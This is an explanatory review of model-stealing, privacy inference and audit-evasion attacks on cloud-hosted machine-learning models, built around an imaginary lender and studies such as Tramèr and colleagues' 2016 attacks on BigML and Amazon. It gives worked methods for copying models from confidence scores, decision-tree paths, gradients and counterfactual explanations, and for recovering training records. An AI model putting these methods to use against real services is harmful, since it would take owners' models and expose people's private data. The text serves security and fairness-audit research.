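# Model theft, data leakage and evasion in fairness and explanation audits of cloud-hosted machine learning

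## What an auditor asks of a hosted model, and who can harm whom

A fairness audit checks whether a machine-learning model treats some groups of people worse than others. Lenders, employers and online platforms use such models to rank or reject people, and many keep the model on a server that outsiders can only query. An outside auditor therefore submits one person's details after another, much as a customer would, and looks for a pattern in the answers.

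Other people can use the answers a model gives an auditor. A competitor can train a copy of the model on them, and an attacker can sometimes infer private facts about a person from them. The company being audited may also recognise the auditor and answer differently from usual. In *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) surveyed research on fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning. They found that researchers had mostly studied the three separately, although a system that makes decisions about people needs all three at once.

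### A lender, its interface and its auditor

An imaginary lender uses a model that scores each loan application and approves those that reach 620. Car dealers and brokers pay a small fee per query to send an applicant's income, debts and other details to the lender's server, which returns a decision. The lender trained the model on the files of past borrowers, which are personal data, as Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) point out about bank loan models in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The lender regards the model as a trade secret. An auditor wants to find out whether the model disadvantages women.

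How much the auditor may see depends partly on who the auditor is. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company; external auditors, whom the company hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. A journalist could buy queries through a broker without telling the lender. A hired auditor may get more than queries, but the lender knows who is auditing the model.

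Cen and Alur also compare what a company could disclose. The lender could show its training data, its training procedure, or the model's architecture without its parameters, the numbers learned in training. None of these is enough to determine how the lender treats applicants, because the same data and procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Access to the trained model does provide evidence of how it treats them, and the lender can grant different levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. The lender could also reveal the probabilities behind each output, or even the parameters.

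Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should have at least black-box access. This lets the lender keep its code and data private, and the same test still works after the lender replaces the model, though it cannot reveal what the developers intended. The results match how the system behaves in practice only if the lender runs the same model for the auditor as for the brokers, and an auditor who sees only the model's answers has no direct way to check this. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that black-box results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice, unlike the answers of human hiring managers, who can misreport their preferences during an audit.

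Interfaces also differ in what they return. The lender's server could send only a label (approve or refuse), a confidence score, or an explanation as well. In a loan example from Google Cloud's reference pages for its hosted models, the model gives approval a probability of 0.4, so the decision is to reject, and the default explanation concerns the rejection. The service can also return a query's nearest neighbours. Allana and colleagues warn that explanations by example can breach privacy when they show actual data points.

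### Measuring unequal treatment

The simplest fairness measure needs only labels. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{woman})$$

Suppose the audit set, the inputs on which the auditor measures the model, holds ten men and eight women, and the lender approves seven of the men and four of the women. The approval rates are 7/10 = 0.70 and 4/8 = 0.50, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the lender had approved one more woman, the gap would have been 0.70 − 0.625 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. A single decision can remove more than half of the gap when the groups are this small, so a serious audit needs many queries. Copying a model usually takes many queries too, so the lender may not be able to tell the two apart.

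A gap does not prove unfair treatment, because the groups may differ in ways relevant to repayment. Ferry and colleagues list other measures, including equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In this example, those are the approval rates among the men and among the women who would repay. The auditor cannot compute these rates from the interface alone, because the server returns decisions but not repayment histories. Even to compute the plain gap, the auditor must know each person's sex, which is a protected attribute (a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment). Cen and Alur report that New York City's rules for audits of hiring software bar inferred or imputed demographic data, which can leave an auditor with too few usable records.

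### What an explanation contains

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a decision. If the lender's score were a weighted sum, with 2 points added for every £1,000 of income and 5 points subtracted for every £1,000 of debt, an applicant with £30,000 of income and £12,000 of debt would get attributions of +60 for income and −60 for debt.

In most models now in use the effect of one feature depends on the others. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory for dividing credit among players, deals with this by averaging. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the formula for feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of features:

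$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and all others take those of a reference record. The square bracket holds the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$, and the fraction weights the changes so that every order of swapping in the applicant's values counts equally. Suppose the lender's actual model, which is not a weighted sum, produces these scores:

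| Record | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved reference applicant | £60,000 | £4,000 | 700 |
| Reference with the refused applicant's income | £30,000 | £4,000 | 640 |
| Reference with the refused applicant's debt | £60,000 | £12,000 | 660 |
| Refused applicant | £30,000 | £12,000 | 580 |

Swapping in the income before the debt lowers the score from 700 to 640, a loss of 60. Swapping it in after the debt lowers the score from 660 to 580, a loss of 80. The Shapley value of income is the average change, −70. The losses for debt are 40 and 60, so its Shapley value is −50. Together the two values account for the whole difference of 120 points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this calculation to credit refusals. It compares the refused applicant with a set of approved applicants, averages the Shapley values over the set, and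 takes the largest as the leading candidate for the stated reason. With the single reference above, that would be income.

The choice of reference can change the attribution. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses gender as an input. With a reference record of zeros, the same model gives the same man's gender an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. An auditor who sees a zero attribution for gender therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores gender. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* also warns that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair.

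A counterfactual explanation instead gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with a refused loan, where the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. If the imaginary lender's score rises evenly with income, an applicant with £12,000 of debt also reaches 620 at exactly £45,000. If the score also falls evenly with debt, the applicant could instead reach 620 by cutting the debt to about £6,700. Wachter and colleagues favour offering several alternatives, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

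They also saw an advantage for companies, which could explain a decision without disclosing how the model works. But the £45,000 is still information about the model, because it marks a point where the decision changes.

Attributions can reveal even more. In the weighted-sum version of the lender's score, anyone who knows the applicant's income can divide the attribution of +60 by 30 to get the weight, 2 points per £1,000, even though the lender never disclosed any parameters. A single division is not enough for more complex models, but attributions can still reveal information about them. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, therefore separates what an attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses. The term "black-box" covers both a server that returns one word and a server that returns a long list of precise numbers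 with every answer.

### Copying, prying and evasion

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The attacker is typically a competitor, or a customer who wants to avoid paying per query. The attack harms the lender, which loses the fees and the secrecy of its model. Researchers call the copy a surrogate and measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original.

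The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible and that finding even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive. These general results give the owner of a simple model little assurance, because work cited by Oksuz and colleagues recovered whole decision trees from counterfactuals. NIST adds that attackers often want the copy for use in further attacks.

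Other attacks harm people by exposing their private information. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs all or part of a private record from a model's outputs or explanations. Anyone who obtains a loan applicant's score and explanation might try to recover her income and debts this way. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer one hidden fact about her, such as her sex or ethnicity. This can succeed even if the lender never asks for that fact, because other features in the application correlate with it.

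Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Whether this matters depends on the data. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. Similarly, a lender might train a model only on borrowers who had fallen into arrears. A prospective employer who found that a job applicant's record was in the training data would learn of the arrears, and this would harm the applicant.

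In audit evasion, also called fairwashing, the model owner is the attacker. The lender gives the auditor answers or explanations that misrepresent how the deployed model treats people. No data are leaked, but the auditor misses a true finding, and the women whom the lender wrongly refuses lose the remedy it might have brought. The owner can mislead through explanations because it usually computes them separately from the decision. Ferry and colleagues cite work that produced fair-looking explanations for an unfair model.

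### Whose record, and who holds the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to name the caller, the data subject and the adversary in every description of an attack. When a broker submits an application to the lender, the broker is the caller and the applicant, whose record the lender explains, is the data subject. The adversary may be a third person, such as a thief who has used his own queries to learn how the lender's explanations vary with the inputs, and who then steals the applicant's explanation from the broker's mailbox. A competitor who sends invented applications is both caller and adversary, and there is no data subject. An auditor who tests the model with real people's files is also a caller, and receives explanations that could expose those people.

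The lender trained its model on the files of past borrowers. The applicant's file is a query record and may never become a training record, but an explanation of the refusal can still expose the applicant. Membership inference concerns training records by definition. Inversion can concern either kind of record, and sources use the term differently. NIST describes it as reconstructing representative examples of the training data, while Ferry and colleagues note that it often targets the data people submit as queries.

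Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways in which an attacker obtains an explanation, and each calls for its own safeguard.

| Way of obtaining the explanation | What it looks like at the lender | Where the safeguard has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The service releases it | A caller sends a query and receives the explanation with the decision | The content of explanations, and query limits tied to identity |
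| The attacker derives it | A caller who receives only decisions trains a surrogate and explains that instead | The decisions and scores themselves |
| Secondary disclosure | An applicant's explanation leaks from a broker's files, or the applicant shares it | Storage, retention and sharing of reports |
| Privileged access | A developer or auditor with inside access computes explanations from the model and its training data | Limits on inside access |
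| A released global artefact | The lender publishes a simple model that approximates its whole scoring logic | A privacy test before publication |

So even if a lender stops giving explanations, an attacker can still derive them from its decisions, and brokers still have the earlier reports.

### How much the explanation adds

An attack that succeeds with explanations might have succeeded without them. To measure the added leakage, Oksuz and colleagues compare the same attacker in both situations:

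$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$M$ measures the success of attack $A$, for example by fidelity, and a higher value means a more successful attack. The attacker has background knowledge $K$, can make up to $Q$ queries and sees the prediction output $o$. In the first term, the attacker also sees the explanation $e$. Suppose a competitor with 1,000 queries reaches a fidelity of 0.80 from the lender's decisions alone and 0.92 from decisions with counterfactuals. The added leakage is 0.12, and the lender accepted the other 0.80 of exposure when it began selling decisions.

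Many published experiments do not isolate this difference, because they change the attack method along with the explanation. In one membership study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, a version of the new attack that used no explanations also substantially outperformed older attacks. Query counts can also mislead, since one request for an explanation may trigger many evaluations of the model on the server. A small $\Delta$ means only that the attack tested gained little from the explanation, and a cleverer attacker may gain more from it.

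### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of what an organisation releases. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, define it for a randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$, such as training a model with added noise. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains a single extra record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set $T$ of possible outcomes,

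$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in T]$$

Let $D$ include a borrower's file and $D'$ omit it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no training result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with the file as without it, so someone who studies the finished model learns almost nothing about whether the file was there. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 2.7. Deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10, where the factor is about 22,000 and the formal guarantee rules out very little. A common variant adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the right-hand side, which loosens the bound slightly. Actual leakage can be much lower than the bound permits, and NIST recommends measuring it with test attacks to complement the theory.

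The lender must also decide what counts as one record. A guarantee that covers one loan file at a time gives a borrower with three loans less protection than a guarantee that covers everything the lender holds on a person.

Differential privacy protects the training records in any explanation that the lender computes from the finished model alone. Any other data used in an explanation need separate protection. For example, a lender that explains refusals by comparison with the files of approved applicants has to protect those files separately. Differential privacy also does not protect a new applicant if her explanation reaches the wrong person, because her file was not in the training data. Facts about whole groups can still leak, and NIST cites several papers in which differential privacy failed to hide them. NIST also states that the method protects the training data but offers no guarantee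 against model extraction, so a competitor can still copy a scoring model trained with differential privacy.

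## BigML and Amazon, 2016: copying models through paid prediction services

By 2016 several cloud services would train a model on a user's data and then answer queries about new cases. Google and BigML, an online machine learning company, also let model owners charge other users for each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined whether a paying customer could copy such a model from its predictions. They attacked models on BigML and Amazon through the ordinary query interface, and every copy in this table gave the same answer as the original on all the inputs they tested.

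| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Artificial data with two features | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal details, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German loans, to predict risk | 1,150 | 631 s | Set by owner |
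| BigML | Decision tree | Survey of how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 s | Set by owner |

The team had trained the target models in its own accounts, so no company lost anything, and it warned the services in February 2016. The German loan tree is the closest to the imaginary lender's model. Copying it took 1,150 queries. BigML's minimum charge was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so a copy could cost as little as 12 cents. A customer who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions would save money by copying the tree first.

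Copying was this cheap because the services returned a confidence score with each label. Amazon gave the score to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. Both services also answered incomplete queries, in which the customer left some features blank.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. With features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ and intercept $b$, the probability is

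$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The attacker chose the features and the service supplied $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in which only the weights and the intercept are unknown. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so the attacker needs $d+1$ queries, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

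An attacker can copy a logistic regression model with two features by sending it three inputs. In this example, the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) return probabilities of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.5, so the log-odds are −1, 1 and 0. The intercept is −1, the log-odds when both features are zero. Raising the first feature to 1 increases the log-odds from −1 to 1, so its weight is 2. Raising the second feature to 1 increases them from −1 to 0, so its weight is 1. For the input (1,1), which the attacker never sent, the copy and the original both give log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.881.

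In local tests on two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy each model. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch. The number needed depends on how many features the model has, not on how many training records the owner collected or how much the training cost.

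Models with more than two classes and small neural networks give equations that have no closed-form solution, but an attacker can solve them numerically. Copying a network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Amazon's service complicated the attack by sorting each numeric feature's values, by default, into bins that held equal numbers of training records and giving each bin its own weight. The attackers did not know where the bins began, so they varied one feature at a time across its range and noted where the output jumped. Amazon's service added nothing to the total for a feature left blank, so a query with only one feature filled in gave them an equation for a single weight.

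### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an applicant, such as whether income exceeds £40,000, until the applicant reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a decision. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same confidence score, so an attacker can't use the scores to set up equations and solve them, but can use them to help identify the leaf.

Suppose the lender used a decision tree, and an applicant with £30,000 of income and £12,000 of debt got "refuse, 0.83412". The attacker sends the same application with £100,000 of income and gets "approve, 0.91205". The two applications ended in different leaves, so the tree must have an income threshold between £30,000 and £100,000. The attacker tries £65,000 and keeps halving the range, and ten queries locate the threshold to within £70. If one of these queries returns a third answer, there is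 a second threshold to find. Once the attacker has done this for every feature, he knows all the conditions for reaching the first leaf. He then starts again from an application that landed in a new leaf, and stops when no new leaves appear.

This path-finding attack can fail when two leaves have the same label and score, because the attacker cannot detect the border between them. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the copy matched it on 92% of test inputs. Incomplete queries solved this problem because, when a feature was blank, BigML stopped at the first test that needed it and returned an answer for that point in the tree. The attackers could start with an empty query, find which feature moved it past the first test, and work downwards. This method matched the steak tree perfectly and reduced the number of queries needed to copy the German loan tree from 1,722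 to 1,150.

The attack is much weaker without this help. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran it on ten trees that they had trained with BigML's default settings, and let the attacker see only the plain prediction. The copies of the eight classification trees agreed with the originals on 54% to 95% of inputs. The other two trees predicted numbers. The attack copied one of them perfectly, using 28,088 queries, because a predicted number can identify a leaf as well as a confidence score does. It reached the one-hour time limit on the other, and that copy matched the original on only 3% of inputs.

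### Copying from labels alone

The obvious defence is to return only the label. Lowd and Meek had already published an attack in 2005 that needs only labels and works on linear models with two classes. The attacker takes one approved and one refused application and repeatedly halves the distance between them until he has a point almost exactly on the border between approval and refusal. Enough such points determine the border. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this attack, 50 times as many as with scores.

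They also tried retraining, which works for more kinds of model than equation solving. The attacker queries the service to label some random inputs, trains their own model on them, queries the service again on the inputs their model is least certain about, and retrains. The table compares the two methods by average number of queries and by how often the copy agrees with the original on test inputs.

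| Type of model | With confidence scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the labels-only copies would cost about 8 cents, $2.60 and $11. The defence multiplied the attacker's work by 20 to 100, but the original attack took so little work that the defence hardly protected the simpler models.

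Later methods reduced the cost further. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) recovered a linear model with 64 features from 900 labels, which would have cost 9 cents. They also copied decision trees from labels alone, which the 2016 team had not attempted. Copying a tree trained on the income data took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for path-finding. The copy was 80.2% accurate and the original 81.2%, but two trees can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people.

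### From a copied model to the training data

A copy can also expose the people whose records trained the original. This happens most directly with kernel logistic regression, which scores a new input by its similarity to a set of stored training records. Those records are among the unknowns in the attacker's equations, so solving the equations recovers them. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model with 20 stored images of handwritten digits. They solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns and obtained recognisable versions of the stored images. In a lending model of this type, the stored records would be the files of past borrowers.

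In a second test, the model stored all 1,257 training images, and the attackers solved for only ten. The results resembled the average training image of each digit, which reveals far less about any single record. None of the major services offered kernel logistic regression at the time. Amazon's ordinary models leaked less sensitive information. Their bin edges showed how the training data were distributed, such as the income below which a given share of borrowers fell.

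An attacker can also run model inversion on a copied model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model that assigned photographs to 40 people. An inversion attack published the year before reconstructed a person's face by adjusting an image until the model was as confident as possible that it showed that person. Each adjustment required more queries, for a total of about 20,600 for one face and 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model first, with 41,216 queries, and ran the inversion on the copy. The copy was imperfect because they had only one equation for every ten unknowns, but the reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model.

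Copying the model first needed about a twentieth as many queries as a direct attack for all 40 faces, but would have needed twice as many for a single face. Copying also took ten hours of computing, while a direct attack took 24 minutes per face, so it saved time only for an attacker who wanted more than about 27 faces.

The face model was unusually exposed because each of its classes was a person. The lender's model has only two classes, approve and refuse, so the same search would produce an application that the model approves with high confidence, rather than a particular borrower's file. A copy still gives an attacker more freedom because, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, the attacker can work on it offline, beyond the original's access controls and usage limits. The lender sees the queries used to build the copy, but not what the attacker does with it.

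Differential privacy still protects past borrowers' records when a model is copied, but it does not prevent the copying. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a useless training procedure that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's records, but an attacker can still solve for its weights.

### What the defences cost a copier and an auditor

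A service can return confidence scores but round them. In the two-feature example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.27, 0.73 and 0.50. The attacker then recovers weights of 1.99 and 0.99 and an intercept of −0.99. All three have shrunk in the same proportion, so the copy still makes the same decisions as the original. In the experiments on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining from labels. Rounding protected trees more, because it makes more leaves return the same answer. For four of the six classification trees, including the German loan tree, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

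Seven years later, *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) found that Amazon, Microsoft and the face-analysis service Face++ still returned exact scores when asked to recognise emotions in photographs. Google returned one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When the researchers coarsened the other services' scores in the same way, the fidelity of copies of Amazon's model fell by an average of 1.68 percentage points. The fidelity of Face++ copies fell on two datasets and rose on two.

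An honest auditor can measure the demographic parity gap from labels alone, so removing the scores does not affect that measurement. It does weaken a paired test, in which the auditor sends two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Suppose the lender's model were a logistic regression that subtracted 0.15 from the log-odds of every woman. If it gave a man a probability of 0.731, it would give an otherwise identical woman 0.701. Scores rounded to two decimals still show the difference, and the auditor can calculate from them that the weight on sex is about −0.15. Rounded to one decimal, both scores are 0.7, so the test no longer detects the difference.

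If the service returns only labels, the auditor sees that both applicants are approved but not that their probabilities differ. The labels differ only for pairs in which the man's probability is between 0.50 and 0.54. To find such pairs, the auditor must search along the boundary between approval and refusal, as an attacker does.

Random errors are worse for the auditor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated a service that gave the wrong label 40% of the time, which is too often for any lender to rely on. Copying the 64-feature model then took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65 instead of 9 cents. Errors at that rate shrink any parity gap to a fifth of its true size, so the 20-point gap in the earlier example would appear as 4 points. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct for it, but would need at least 25 times as many test applicants to measure the gap as precisely.

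Chandrasekaran and colleagues see more promise in errors that depend on the input. In the version they tested, the service used a slightly different model for each query, so the answers varied mainly near the border. This defeated their best methods. A simpler method still worked, but a close copy took about ten million queries, which would cost $1,000 at Amazon's price. The varying answers would also hamper an auditor's paired tests, since labels-only tests depend on applications near the border.

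The lender also cannot rely on a query limit. An auditor who sends 1,000 varied applications to a logistic regression with 50 features, and keeps the scores, has about 20 times as many equations as are needed to copy the model. A limit low enough to prevent copying would also prevent the audit. The lender can instead restrict what the auditor may do with the scores, and the auditor has to store them as carefully as it would store the model.

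### Copying conventional models since 2016

Equation solving still matters to lenders because they still use simple models. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, and that rules on explanation and documentation favour linear ones.

Recent attacks can copy more types of model with few queries. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the type of model, has a sample of realistic inputs and sees probabilities. With 1,000 queries, the researchers' copy of a logistic regression that sorted records into 17 crops reached a fidelity of 91.6%. They trained their copies on the labels and used the probabilities only to choose queries. The result understates the risk to that model. It has seven features, so the 2016 method should recover it completely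 with 17 × 8 = 136 queries if the probabilities are exact.

The newer results do not support the 2016 team's suspicion that random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, would resist copying better than single models. On the crop data, the copy of a forest reached 91.3% and the copy of a single tree reached 89.9%. On a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 73.4% and 49.6%.

Single trees are still hard to copy from ordinary predictions in some cases, but counterfactual explanations make copying them much easier. In many settings, Oksuz and colleagues' attack on trees needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

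## A refused loan and its counterfactual: copying models from explanations

Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its scoring model with a simpler rule that approves an applicant when 2 × income + savings is at least 10, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with £30,000 of income and £20,000 of savings, written (3, 2), scores 8. The lender refuses her and tells her the nearest profile it would have approved, which is (3.8, 2.4), or £38,000 of income and £24,000 of savings.

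She can work out the whole rule from this one answer. A straight line separates the profiles that the lender approves from those it refuses. The shortest route from her profile to that line meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction of the linear rule's weights. Her route is (0.8, 0.4), so income counts twice as much as savings. The weights are 2 and 1, or a multiple of them that leads to the same decisions. The new profile lies on the line, so its total, 2 × 3.8 + 2.4 = 10, is the threshold.

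An auditor can use the same precision to detect unequal thresholds. Suppose the lender required women to reach 10.5 and men to reach 10. It would refuse both a man and a woman with the profile (3, 2), so the decisions alone would not reveal the difference. If the service holds sex fixed, the man's counterfactual is (3.8, 2.4) and the woman's is (4, 2.5). She needs £2,000 more income and £1,000 more savings than he does.

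### When one counterfactual is enough

Otto and colleagues prove that a single exact counterfactual can reveal a linear rule with any number of features, provided that every feature can take any value and the service returns the truly nearest profile. The service must also measure distance smoothly, as ordinary straight-line distance does, and the attacker must know which distance it uses. The result covers logistic regression because its decisions also depend on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold.

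A real lender does not meet some of these conditions. Applicants have a whole number of dependants, and a useful explanation will not suggest a lower age. The service may also rescale the features before measuring distance. If it halved savings, the applicant would receive (3.5, 3), and an attacker who did not know about the halving would conclude that savings count twice as much as income.

Some distance measures reveal less about the model than others. Suppose the service minimises the sum of the absolute changes in each feature. The smallest change that gains 2 points is then to raise income alone by £10,000, so the applicant gets (4, 2), which gives her one point on the line but not the weight of savings. A second applicant at (3, 0) gets (5, 0), and the line through (4, 2) and (5, 0) is the whole rule. The general method that Otto and colleagues describe takes one more query than there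 are features. Advice to change a single feature is also easier to follow, so this distance measure suits both the applicant and the lender.

A service can also return a profile that lies a set distance beyond the line, so that an applicant who meets it is not refused again after a small drop in income. Otto and colleagues call this a robust counterfactual and find that it doubles the number of requests an attacker needs. The table applies their results and the previous section's equation solving to a linear rule with 50 features.

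| What the service returns | Requests needed for a copy |
|---|---|
| Exact confidence score | 51 |
| Nearest profile by straight-line distance | 1 |
| Nearest profile by sum of absolute changes | 51 |
| Robust profile by straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 plain decision |
| Robust profile by sum of absolute changes | 51, plus 51 plain decisions |

The figures for robust profiles assume that the attacker knows the safety margin. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) removes that assumption by requesting the counterfactual of a counterfactual. Suppose the lender recommends profiles that reach 11, so the applicant at (3, 2) gets (4.2, 2.6). If she submits that profile and asks what would get it refused, a service with the same margin returns (3.4, 2.2), which reaches 9. The midpoint of the two answers, (3.8, 2.4), is on the line.

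The lender can block this second request by explaining only refusals, as Wang and colleagues suggest. This restriction does not protect a linear rule, because the step from (3, 2) to (4.2, 2.6) already gives the weights. The attacker can then find the threshold by submitting profiles along that step and repeatedly halving the gap between the last refusal and the first approval. Ten decisions without explanations are enough to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the original gap.

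Someone who cannot send new queries, such as a thief with a broker's files, can also learn from old answers. The first applicant's counterfactual was about 0.89 units away from her, so the lender must refuse everyone within that distance of her profile, or it would have named somebody nearer. Decisions alone allow similar deductions. If the lender approves (5, 3) and refuses (3, 2), it must also refuse (1, 1), which lies further along the same line. Otto and colleagues give efficient tests that find every decision that can be deduced from a set of old answers.

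### Gradients

A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each input rises. For images, an explanation tool can display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the output most. The gradient of the lender's total is (2, 1) for every applicant, so one gradient query reveals the weights of a linear model.

Milli and colleagues extended this to neural networks in 2019. According to Oksuz and colleagues, they found that an attacker can recover a two-layer network with $h$ hidden units using $O(h \log h)$ gradient queries if the units' weights are independent of one another. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. As the input changes, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches, then jumps by an amount that depends on that unit's weights. The attacker can therefore identify the units by moving the input along a line and observing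 the jumps.

With labels alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $d \times h$, where $d$ is the number of features and $h$ is the number of hidden units. For 784-pixel images and 100 hidden units, ignoring constant factors, copying the model takes about 460 gradient queries, compared with 78,400 label queries. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while reaching the same accuracy with labels took 1,000 queries.

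Much of this saving comes from the size of each answer. A gradient for a 784-pixel image contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain 7,840, while 1,000 labels are only 1,000 digits. The saving also shrank for larger networks. Copying two standard image classifiers took about a tenth as many gradient queries as label queries, and that was only to reach a lower accuracy.

Miura and colleagues studied an attacker who has no images and must invent the queries. Their copy of a small-photograph classifier reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries that returned gradients, while a comparable attack without gradients took 20 million queries. Explanations that smooth or average the gradient also helped the attacker on two simpler image collections, but were less effective on the photographs. The attack's success depends on how much of the original gradient remains in the explanation.

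### Counterfactuals of neural networks and trees

A neural network's boundary can curve, so one counterfactual no longer reveals all of it. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues instead trained a surrogate model on queries paired with their counterfactuals, which have the opposite labels. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copy reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries on census records used to predict income. The attacker knew each feature's distribution but not how the features varied together.

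Even an attacker with no knowledge of the distribution could do better than an older attack that used eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the distribution. Obtaining several varied counterfactuals per query improved the attack further. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering applicants several alternatives, so lenders who follow that advice could make their models easier to copy.

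Training on a query and its counterfactual can put the copy's threshold in the wrong place, a problem Wang and colleagues call decision boundary shift. Suppose again that the lender recommends profiles that reach 11, and the attacker has a refused profile at 8 and an approved one at 11. A learning method that separates the two confidently puts the threshold midway, at 9.5, so the copy approves some applicants whom the lender refuses. The error grows as the query gets further from the lender's threshold. If the attacker instead trains on the counterfactual at 11 and the counterfactual of that profile, at 9, the midpoint is 10, which matches the lender's threshold.

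Wang and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on two artificial datasets, two sets of credit records and a set of house prices. Over 100 runs, their method had the highest average agreement on all five datasets when queries were few. This advantage faded as queries increased. Each pair also takes two requests. On the real datasets, counterfactuals based on straight-line distance produced better copies from few queries than those based on absolute changes, as the linear case suggests.

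*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that recovers decision trees exactly, with far fewer queries than path-finding. The attacker picks a region of possible applicants, submits the profile at its centre and asks for the nearest profile within the region that gets a different decision. If no such profile exists, everyone in the region gets the same decision. Otherwise, the answer shows where the tree has a threshold, and the attacker splits the region there and repeats the process in both parts.

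Suppose the lender's tree approves applicants with more than £40,000 of income and no more than £14,000 of debt. The attacker considers incomes up to £100,000 and debts up to £20,000, and the service measures each change in income or debt as a share of that feature's range.

| Region | Centre: income, debt | Nearest different decision in the region |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £50,000, £10,000: approved | Income of £40,000 |
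| Income up to £40,000 | £20,000, £10,000: refused | None |
| Income above £40,000 | £70,000, £10,000: approved | Debt just above £14,000 |
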